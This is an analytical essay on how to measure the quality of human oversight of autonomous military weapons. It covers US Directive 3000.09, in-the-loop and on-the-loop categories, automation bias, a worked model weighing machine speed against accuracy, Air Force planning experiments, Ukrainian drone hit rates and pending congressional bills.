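# Measuring the quality of human oversight of autonomous military systems

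## Where human judgement enters the use of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Human oversight of such a weapon means everything people do to govern it: setting its limits, authorising its use, monitoring it, stopping it if necessary, and reviewing what it did. Armed forces commonly promise that people will exercise judgement over these weapons, but few say how to tell whether that judgement is good. Measuring its quality starts with identifying the decisions people make.

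Weapons that can, under defined conditions, choose and attack a target without a person firing that shot are older than the current debate about artificial intelligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, which defends a ship at close range, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles, and loitering munitions of the Harpy type, which circle over an area until they find a target. The Israeli Harpy could attack radar transmitters this way from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. But people decide where to send a Harpy and what it may treat as a target before it attacks.

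### One mission from order to review

*Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, July 2026), by Eric Wesley, a retired US Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, describes a commander who authorises an autonomous system to operate for one hour, inside fixed boundaries, against enemy armoured vehicles. Wesley and Poynton use the case to argue that human judgement can be meaningful well before the final second. Poynton heads a defence technology company and so has a commercial stake in the field, but the case is useful whether or not one accepts the argument.

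The example mission used from here on adapts theirs and adds invented numbers, which describe no real weapon. A commander sends an autonomous system against enemy armoured vehicles for one hour in a bounded area. The system announces 20 intended attacks, one every three minutes on average, and a supervisor can veto each of them. Over ten such missions it announces 200 attacks, of which 20 are wrong. An attack is wrong if the ground truth (what the target really was, on evidence independent of the system and its supervisor) is something other than an enemy armoured vehicle, such as a tractor or a friendly troop carrier.

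People make decisions in this mission long before the first announcement. The commander chooses the mission and the class of target, and someone then turns "enemy armoured vehicles" into characteristics that software can match, such as shape, size and heat. This step can introduce mistakes. Some armies build ambulances on the same chassis as their troop carriers, so a description broad enough to match every troop carrier may also match the ambulances.

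The next judgement is how large an area the weapon may cover and for how long. The commander knows less about who is inside the area as time passes, so a longer or wider mission relies more on forecasts. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, is the standing US policy on these weapons. It requires them to be designed to complete their engagements (attacks on particular targets) within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from the operator.

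The commander also sets a confidence threshold. In a typical design, the software scores each object it detects for how closely it resembles the target description, and the system must not attack anything that scores below the threshold. A higher threshold spares more tractors but lets more tanks escape. The right setting depends on which mistake is worse, which the software cannot determine. Abort conditions are events that end the attack or the whole mission without human intervention, such as a lost navigation signal or people on foot close to the target.

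All of these choices belong to direction, the part of oversight that people complete before launch. So does authorisation, when a named person accepts the mission as planned and becomes answerable for it. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. It also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service, in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), takes to mean human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. On that reading, a mission could satisfy US policy even if people exercised nearly all of their judgement before take-off, so it would be odd to assess the quality of oversight only by what the supervisor does during the mission.

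After launch, the supervisor watches the announcements and either lets each attack go ahead or vetoes it. With 20 announcements in an hour, the supervisor has an average of three minutes for each, but several could come at once if a column of vehicles came round a hill.

The supervisor or the commander can also terminate the mission, which stops all the remaining attacks instead of the single attack a veto stops. The reasons for terminating are usually broader than those for a veto, such as the system repeatedly making the same mistake or refugees starting to cross the area. Both powers depend on a working communications link. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that jamming, terrain or distance can cut the link between an unmanned system and its operator. If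 that happens in the invented mission, the supervisor can neither see the announcements nor veto them, and the only human judgement left is what the commander wrote into the limits and abort conditions.

The last stage is review, in which people compare what the system and the supervisor did with what was actually there. Review depends on records, and Wesley and Poynton stipulate that the system records every action so that investigators can reconstruct it. The directive requires senior officials to verify that a monitoring regime is in place before they approve the fielding of weapons that need their review. Monitoring seems less consistent in practice. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines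 for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, ten of more than 300 projects, and it includes some projects at an early stage and some that are not weapons.

### Three categories of autonomy

US policy classifies weapons mainly by what the operator does rather than by how technically sophisticated the weapon is. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subset that still select their own targets but are designed to let operators step in and terminate engagements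 "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The directive's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class of targets does not count, and neither does a specific type, such as one model of tank. The commander in the invented mission has named a class, so the system selects the targets, and because a supervisor can veto each attack, the mission falls into the operator-supervised category. The weapon would not qualify for the exemptions that the directive gives to certain supervised weapons, such as those defending a ship or a base from sudden attack. Senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived the review for urgent military need.

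If the commander had instead picked out one formation of tanks from a reconnaissance image, the same machine, flying for the same hour, would count as semi-autonomous. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier and the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The text of the directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. The commander chose those tanks, but the software now determines which vehicles in the area they are.

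Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each engagement, while a person on the loop can stop a system that otherwise proceeds without approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. The first match is inexact, because an operator who selects a formation of ten tanks has made one decision that may lead to up to ten engagements. The stricter sense of "in the loop", which requires approval for each engagement, is more useful for measurement because it gives an assessor a decision to score every time.

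These definitions may change. Bondar and Mande report that a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. No revised text appears to have been public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 wording is still the one to use.

### The same hardware at different levels

An outsider cannot tell which category a weapon is in from its capabilities alone. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working with the Patriot system in the late 1970s, explains in an essay for the think tank CNAS (2017) that Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic operating mode. A battery's level of autonomy therefore depends on which mode its crew selects.

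Whether the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, operate autonomously or semi-autonomously depends mostly on procedure. According to Just Security, the drone can carry out the entire mission cycle by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. If units do use the drones this way, their makers and users have chosen to run a weapon capable of autonomous attack as a semi-autonomous one.

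Specialist descriptions of the same weapon can disagree. In July 2026, the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun turret for shooting down drones. TechSpot reports that the turret finds and tracks targets autonomously, then presents them to an operator for approval to fire, which would put the operator in the loop. Janes, a defence publisher, calls the system fully autonomous with a human on the loop. The turret may support both arrangements, or one description may be careless. To learn what the Marine at the control panel will decide, a reader has to find the operating procedure.

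*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis and makes the general point that organisations can employ the same technology differently through their protocols, doctrine, training and certification. A finding about human oversight therefore applies to the combination of a weapon, a procedure and a trained crew. If the procedure changes, the finding may no longer hold, even if the hardware stays the same.

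### Software that recommends targets

Many of the human decisions that matter involve decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets but do not release weapons. Armed forces like these systems because they can process more data than human analysts can. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions uses from logistics and recruitment to intelligence and targeting. A prominent example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting. Just Security notes that in the 2026 war with Iran, AI automated or advised on steps before and after the firing of a weapon.

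The directive covers only weapon systems, so it is usually read as excluding decision-support software. Bondar and Mande argue that the lethal decision happens in the software that chooses what to strike, so the directive's definition should cover any agent able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or a command post. Their argument is strong for software that will one day task weapons unaided. But their definition would still leave out software that sends every recommendation to a person for approval, where much depends on how well that person reviews the recommendations.

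The two kinds of system can feel much alike to the people using them. The officer who approves a target on a ranked list and the operator who approves a turret's shot both accept or reject something that software found first, and neither normally sees the candidates that the software discarded. The officer will often have more time, and other people may check the target again before anyone fires. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that, in a perfect world, the system would take over the technical detail and people would spend more of their time on larger questions such as compliance with the law of war.

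### What a recorded approval shows

One reason to doubt that they go that way is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Kahn and colleagues warn that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into crucial and even obvious errors. The habit could form in the invented mission because nine announcements in ten are correct, so a supervisor who checks carefully will mostly find that the checking made no difference. Real accidents rarely have a single cause. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents and killed three crew members. According to Wesley and Poynton's summary, a Defense Science Board review found that operator trust combined with faulty identification, poor situational awareness, operating protocols, displays and software.

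In July 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Missile defence would be exempt. For the first five years commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. This second requirement is more relevant here because it calls for an independent check, whereas a click could satisfy the word "approval". Wesley and Poynton write that the click may "become a ritual" for an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm the system's conclusion.

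A log of attacks and vetoes doesn't show whether a supervisor exercised judgement. Suppose a supervisor vetoes none of the 200 attacks announced in the ten invented missions, of which 180 were correct. The log would be the same whether the supervisor had studied every image and been fooled 20 times or had left the room. If the procedure had put the supervisor in the loop, requiring approval for each attack, the log would hold 200 approvals, which would prove only that somebody was present and pressed a button. A supervisor who vetoed 20 of the 200 attacks at random might look more conscientious, but would stop, on average, only two of the wrong attacks, along with 18 correct ones. The log would look no different from that of a supervisor who had picked out all 20 mistakes.

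## Does the advantage come from machine speed or from human direction?

Measuring the quality of a supervisor's vetoes takes time, records and people who can establish what the right decisions were. An armed force has little reason to fund that work if the side with the faster machines wins, but more if the machines' value depends on the people who configure and direct them.

### The case for speed

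Arguments about speed in war usually go back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot who described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). Each side's action changes what the other must observe next. A side that completes the cycle faster can act again before its opponent has dealt with the previous move, so the opponent keeps making decisions about a situation that no longer exists. Boyd meant more than quick reflexes. He gave most weight to orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they see, and acting sooner does not help a pilot who has misread the situation.

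The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* applies the cycle to AI. Software can shrink the first two steps to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. An enemy willing to remove the person from the decision would run its cycle orders of magnitude faster. The piece argues mainly from cyber operations, where one industry tracker found that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack exploiting it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The piece concedes that its conclusion is harder to apply to lethal weapons. An enemy that removes people from its decisions also removes a check on its mistakes, and how much it gains depends on how often its machines are right and what it loses when they are wrong.

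Machine speed helps most clearly in defence against missiles and drones. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay recalls that automation in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles, was justified by how quickly the system would have to decide. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which hunts incoming Russian drones and needs no human approval for each interception. A second opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that, when drones arrive in large numbers, requiring approval for each shot can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. But people write the Octopus's rules of engagement beforehand, so its speed doesn't replace human direction.

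Jamming is a reason for autonomy that doesn't depend on machine speed. If the enemy cuts the link between a drone and its operator, the drone can attack only autonomously, however quick the operator is. *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, identifies electronic warfare as one of the main reasons for developing autonomous systems in Ukraine. But an expert UNN interviewed expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. An operator can guide a drone to the right area before losing contact, whereas a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

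The Pentagon has made speed official policy. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he calls military AI a race and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He orders officials to measure deployment velocity and operational cycle time, and to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also wants officials to remove whatever slows fielding, including in test, evaluation and certification.

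Most of this concerns how fast the department learns, buys and updates, and a force could do all three quickly while still giving each supervisor three minutes per attack. But some ambitions concern the pace of attack. The US Air Force's "Dragon" initiative aims to hit 1,000 targets an hour, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, which would leave under four seconds for the average strike decision. The January strategy also calls for metrics of AI usage and "mission impact", but none for the quality of human decisions. Officials who must report cycle times every month, but not how many mistakes people caught, will probably focus on shortening cycle times.

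### The case for direction

Avi Goldfarb, a business-school professor, and Lindsay reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the economics of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which they match to Boyd's four steps. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing. Judgement means specifying how much each possible outcome is worth. In the invented mission, the software makes a prediction when it identifies a warm shape under a tree as an armoured vehicle. Deciding how bad it would be to hit an ambulance by mistake requires judgement.

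Machine learning has made prediction cheaper. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as when cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheaper prediction increases the demand for data and judgement in the same way. A prediction is no better than the data behind it, and people must decide what the results are worth before they can act on it sensibly. An armed force that can make thousands of predictions therefore has more use for good data and for people who can set its goals and limits.

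The task determines whether people need to exercise judgement before the mission or during it. If a commander can define in advance the conditions for each action, one judgement can cover many cases and machines can carry it out. Direction this thorough leaves people little to do afterwards. If the situation is too varied or ambiguous for such rules, someone must judge each prediction afresh, and the work spreads to people more junior than the commander.

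Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. They expect people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are limited and goals are unclear. Intelligence and planning often have plenty of data but require hard judgements, so people and machines work together there. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, as in their example of a targeting error. The invented mission has the same problem, because "Attack enemy armoured vehicles" is a clear order but the system may detect only half a vehicle through smoke.

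The advantage also depends on how the enemy responds. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an opponent who faces good prediction to invent tactics absent from the training data, corrupt the data or present targets that are morally harder to attack. In an early example from the Vietnam War, US forces used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos. A history of automated targeting by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges the expensive project mildly successful at best and notes that the enemy spoofed it easily. Faster computers would have processed the false signals sooner, but the resulting targets would still have been false.

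Their longer, peer-reviewed article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), also concludes that reliance on AI will make people more important in war. But better prediction does not always make human judgement more valuable. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), which sets out the underlying theory in a formal model, finds that prediction and judgement complement each other only as long as judgement is not too difficult. In complex environments, the effect depends largely on whether better prediction makes it possible to automate the decision. Under this theory, better machines could therefore reduce the demand for human judgement in some military tasks.

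The economic argument also doesn't show whether the people in charge will judge well. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, objects that the pitfalls of AI-enabled weapons don't disappear just because a human is in the loop. That is a fair warning against treating the presence of people as the advantage. Poor judgement also does more harm if more now depends on human judgement.

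Summers (2026) makes a different, political argument for human direction in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an essay for War on the Rocks. He calls good oversight a source of strategic advantage because restraint helps to hold alliances together and keeps voters' consent for a war. He imagines a lawful strike on an enemy commander who is also involved in secret ceasefire talks. Even if the system identifies the man correctly and the legal adviser approves the strike, killing him could end the talks and prolong the war, and finding him faster would not reduce that risk.

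Summers accepts that current review procedures cannot keep up with the tempo of the recent Iran war, and he wants AI to help reviewers by challenging each proposed target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. His argument that oversight brings advantage is plausible, but it rests on history and invented cases. Nobody can yet say how many allies a given improvement in oversight keeps, or how the value of keeping them compares with that of a faster strike. European Leadership Network's *AI enables strategic stupidity that should terrify Europe* offers a similar, recent example. US forces killed much of Iran's senior leadership within four weeks, yet the purpose of the war remained unclear. Critics and defenders of the war would still disagree about how much the speed achieved.

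### A model of value per hour

A small calculation shows when each side is right. Let p be the share of engagements that are correct, V the value of a correct one and C the cost of a wrong one. Then:

Value per hour = rate × [p·V − (1 − p)·C]

The bracketed term is the average value of one engagement, and the rate multiplies it. In the invented mission, 18 of the 20 attacks each hour are correct, so p is 0.9 if nobody vetoes anything. V is set at 1, so the unit of value is one enemy armoured vehicle destroyed. The commander can improve the mission by doubling the rate to 40 attacks an hour or by raising p to 0.95. Better direction might raise p, for example by keeping the system away from a road that ambulances use. A supervisor who vetoed one of the two wrong attacks each hour, and no correct ones, would have nearly the same effect, since 18 of the remaining 19 attacks would be correct.

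| Cost of a wrong attack (C) | Mission as planned | Rate doubled | p raised to 0.95 | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 28 | 17 | 34 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | −22 | −44 | −1 | −2 |

If a wrong attack does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the faster system is clearly better. If it does nine times as much, the 18 correct attacks exactly offset the two wrong ones, so doubling the attack rate gains nothing. At 20 times, doubling the rate doubles the net loss. Even the more accurate system has a slight net loss at that ratio, so the best order would be not to launch.

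The two improvements are equally good when C is about 5.7. Below that, this commander should prefer the doubled rate, and above it the higher accuracy. This threshold depends on the invented numbers, but in general, when the average engagement does more harm than good, more engagements per hour make things worse. The last column also shows that better direction can make speed more valuable. When C is 9, the doubled rate is worth nothing if p stays at 0.9, but 10 units an hour if the commander first raises p to 0.95.

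Before any of this works, someone has to choose C, which represents how bad a wrong attack is. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this choice judgement. C also varies within a single mission, because hitting an empty tractor is less bad than hitting a full ambulance. A commander who says that speed matters most is implicitly claiming that wrong attacks do little harm or are very rare.

The model treats speed and accuracy as independent, which they seldom are. Doubling the rate would cut the supervisor's average time per attack from three minutes to 90 seconds, which might lower p. The doubled rate would still be worthwhile if p stayed above about 0.78 with C at 2, or above about 0.87 with C at 5. Conversely, suppose the commander raises the confidence threshold, so that p rises to 0.95 but the system attacks only 12 targets an hour. The mission's value then drops from 14 to about 10 with C at 2, but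 rises from 0 to 6 with C at 9.

For air defence, the calculation also needs a term for delay, because an interceptor that fires after the drone has struck achieves nothing. Suppose that 20 interceptions an hour each wait for approval and half of the shots come too late. Late correct shots are worth nothing, but wrong shots still do their harm. With p at 0.9 and C at 2, the defence is worth 5 units an hour. Raising p to 0.95 while keeping the delay increases that to 7.5, and removing the delay instead increases it to 14. Removing the approval step would still be better than keeping the delay even if p fell to 0.8.

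Reaction time matters in this case, whereas the earlier calculation concerned the number of attacks per hour. Advocates of speed often switch between the two. A missile that arrives in 20 seconds is a good reason to automate the interception, but it isn't evidence that a system searching for tanks over an hour should attack twice as many. Wrong shots in air defence can also do serious harm, as the aircrews killed by Patriot batteries in 2003 show, so a short deadline isn't enough by itself to decide whether to automate.

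### The Air Force's planning experiments

The most quoted recent evidence for machine speed comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments in 2025 that tested decision-support software for planning.

In the second experiment, machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone, according to an official account on the Department of War's website. Two participating companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Their accuracy was only on par with the humans'. In one case, the organisers found that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports a general's estimate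 that the machines worked about 400 times faster than people, and his caution that some of the plans were not viable.

A commander can use only a few of those plans. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours per problem. The extra options are useful only if a person or other software can pick out a good one. Prediction has become easy here, and choosing between the results has become the bottleneck, much as Goldfarb and Lindsay expected.

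In the third experiment, in September 2025, six industry teams and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators, according to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. They had to devise courses of action, or sequences of steps for carrying out a commander's intent, for problems such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base. The software took less than a minute, and evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's solutions viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. The trial took place at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis's unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas, although some later accounts place it on Nellis Air Force Base.

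Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the human operators had one hour to solve unfamiliar problems spanning several kinds of warfare, and that the time pressure was deliberate. The participants had mostly trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that people and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. We can't infer from a result with stressed novices on new problems how experienced planners would do on familiar ones. But people in war also face new problems under stress, so the comparison still has some relevance.

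The machine that scored 97% also had a lot of human help. Its developers had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. Measuring how much of the score came from that preparation would require running the machine on the original briefing. Henley gives no score for the other tools. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' products was ready for operational use, and that proposing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

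An article in War on the Rocks on shrinking headquarters staffs calls a plan "viable" if it could work given constraints such as fuel and the available forces. A plan to kill the commander in Summers's example could be viable in this sense and still be unwise. The same article reports that experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some machine options unworkable.

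DASH therefore gives good evidence that software can outpace people at one planning step, and some evidence that a well-prepared tool can also make fewer errors. It gives little evidence about whether speed or human direction creates the advantage, because the third experiment did not separate the two. The machines were faster, the best one was also more accurate, and people had carefully prepared its data.

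### Hit rates in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine comes from combat rather than a controlled trial. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS in March 2025, Kateryna Bondar estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. She calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is cautious given that the midpoints of her ranges, 15% and 75%, imply a fivefold one. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports from the same study that units can therefore often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

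The estimates draw on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and drone makers. Manufacturers benefit from high numbers, and units may have used the better drones on easier targets or given them to better crews. Bondar also cautions that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces may expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. But the reported gain is so large that such selection alone seems unlikely to explain it, and the mechanism is well understood. The software needs neither a steady radio link nor a skilled pilot over the last stretch of the flight.

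That mechanism has little to do with a faster decision cycle, since a person can choose the target and leave the drone to finish the approach. The success rate is the share of drones that hit what the operator sent them to hit, whereas p in the model is the share of attacks aimed at the right thing. If operators choose badly, better terminal guidance means that drones hit more of the wrong targets. In the model, guidance mostly raises the rate of completed attacks, so it is very valuable when people have chosen well and a wrong attack does little harm compared with the benefit of a correct one.

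Bondar found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that found, selected and attacked targets on its own. The technology has since spread. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, from September 2026, describes large trials run by the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, the country's defence technology accelerator. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, then detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. Detecting the vehicle is closer to the invented mission than following a target an operator has already marked. But a drone that attacks any vehicle it sees could do well on a course where the target is the only vehicle. To estimate p, the organisers would have to add tractors, ambulances and friendly carriers.

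### The rise and fall of the human chess coach

Chess has a longer record of people directing fast machines. In freestyle chess, players may use computers and consult anyone they like during a game. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win an online freestyle tournament against a field that included grandmasters with their own chess programs. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed their win to how well they used the machines and concluded that a better process could beat both greater chess skill and greater computing power.

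Human direction helped while chess programs had weaknesses that people could recognise and work around. For several years, Cramton and Stephen's story seemed to show that good direction would always add something. But modern programs play so much better than any person that overruling their moves usually makes things worse, and little remains of the advantage Cramton and Stephen found.

Advocates of human direction in war should take that seriously, since military software will improve too. But chess suits machines unusually well. The rules stay fixed, both players see the whole board, and everybody agrees what winning means. Programs can also play millions of practice games and learn the true result of each. The closest military tasks are narrow ones with quick and reliable feedback, such as keeping a drone pointed at a vehicle, and the human contribution to those may fade as it did in chess.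 Choosing C is different because it can involve judgments that chess never requires, such as whether an action would upset an ally.

### Separating the two effects

None of these comparisons changed a machine's speed while holding human direction constant. A suitable experiment would run the same system at two speeds, using two sets of orders at each speed. One set would be hurried, with a broad target description and a loosely drawn area. The other would come from trained people with time to set boundaries, thresholds and abort conditions. All four combinations would be tested in the same simulated scenarios, with the ground truth known in advance and values for V and C fixed before the first run.

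Under the model, if the hurried orders gave the invented mission's p of 0.9 and the careful ones gave 0.95, then with C at 9 the hurried orders would be worth nothing at either speed. The careful ones would be worth 10 units an hour on the slow system and 20 on the fast one, so speed would add value only with careful orders. With C at 2, the fast system with hurried orders would produce 28 units an hour and the slow one with careful orders 17, which would support the advocates of speed on that task.

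The first runs should exclude supervisors, because a faster system leaves them less time for each decision, which would make the effect of speed hard to separate from the effect of workload. The experimenters could add supervisors later, along with some targets that become worthless after a few seconds and a human opponent free to use decoys. Independent judges would have to rate the two sets of orders before any run, using a standard that does not depend on how the mission turns out. If "good direction" simply meant whichever orders produced the better result, the benefit of good direction would be true by definition.

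## Choosing the standard of good judgement

Judges who rate a commander's orders before the mission runs need a standard to rate them against. Official policy rarely provides one. Several governments and alliances have adopted wording on human judgement or control, but most of it requires that people have an opportunity to judge, without describing what good judgement is.

### The American directive and its overdue revision

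Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to "allow" the people in charge of them to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "unintended engagement", but not "appropriate" or "judgment". The US government has defended "appropriate" as flexible, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. This flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both ships' guns and weapons that search for tanks for an hour, but it leaves an assessor without a standard.

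The word "allow" is also weak. A weapon can meet this design rule if its veto button works, however badly the supervisor uses it. Two other provisions deal more directly with the operator. The military departments must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgement, and before fielding, senior officials must verify that tests or trials "have demonstrated" that the displays, doctrine and training together enable operators to do so. The directive therefore requires a demonstration but gives no measure or pass mark for it. For the machine, by contrast, it directs officials to develop evaluation metrics and minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The nearest equivalent for people is an instruction to write testable requirements for the department's AI ethics principles, one of which is that personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care.

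The glossary is more helpful about outcomes. It defines an unintended engagement as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. It also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. A supervisor in the invented mission who vetoed all 20 attacks every hour would prevent every unintended engagement but would not meet the directive's aim. A score consistent with the directive must therefore count both wrong attacks allowed and correct attacks stopped.

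On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes the order as a response to AI's rapidly evolving capabilities. No new text appears to have been public three months after the deadline.

A new text could exist without being public. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not disclose. The doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not include any.

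Officials have publicly described the current rule as stricter than it is. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The 2023 text does not require this, and autonomous weapons, as it defines them, operate without a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that it was meant to adapt to new technology. He is less worried about the revision than some members of Congress are, but he would like legislation to secure the human role in decisions to use force.

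### Two attempts in Congress

H.R. 9729, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, would make any use of force involving an autonomous or AI-enabled system subject to "human command responsibility", a phrase the bill does not define. In a press release, the Office of Rep. Tom Barrett (*Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight*, 2026) says the bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the word "judgment" does not appear in the bill's text.

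The bill's firmest demand is that the Pentagon identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force. In the invented mission, this would identify the commander and the supervisor, so an assessor would at least know whose judgement to examine. The bill also requires an independent check on "any target", using a secondary source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence", which is harder to interpret. If each vehicle is a target, the supervisor needs 20 such checks an hour, but if the target is a class of vehicle, a staff officer could comply before take-off with one report that enemy armour is in the area. The check could apparently also rely on data that AI had partly generated.

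The Pentagon would also have to tell Congress, within a year, how much the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. That requirement covers the drawbacks of oversight but not its benefits. If a supervisor vetoed two attacks on ambulances and one on a tank, the report could list three prevented attacks without noting that two of them would have been mistakes.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 is more detailed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the directive's phrase and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Systems would need to permit supervision and intervention, include fail-safes for manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Bloomberg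 Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would essentially ban lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". But NOTUS points out that the draft does not specify what that judgement would involve.

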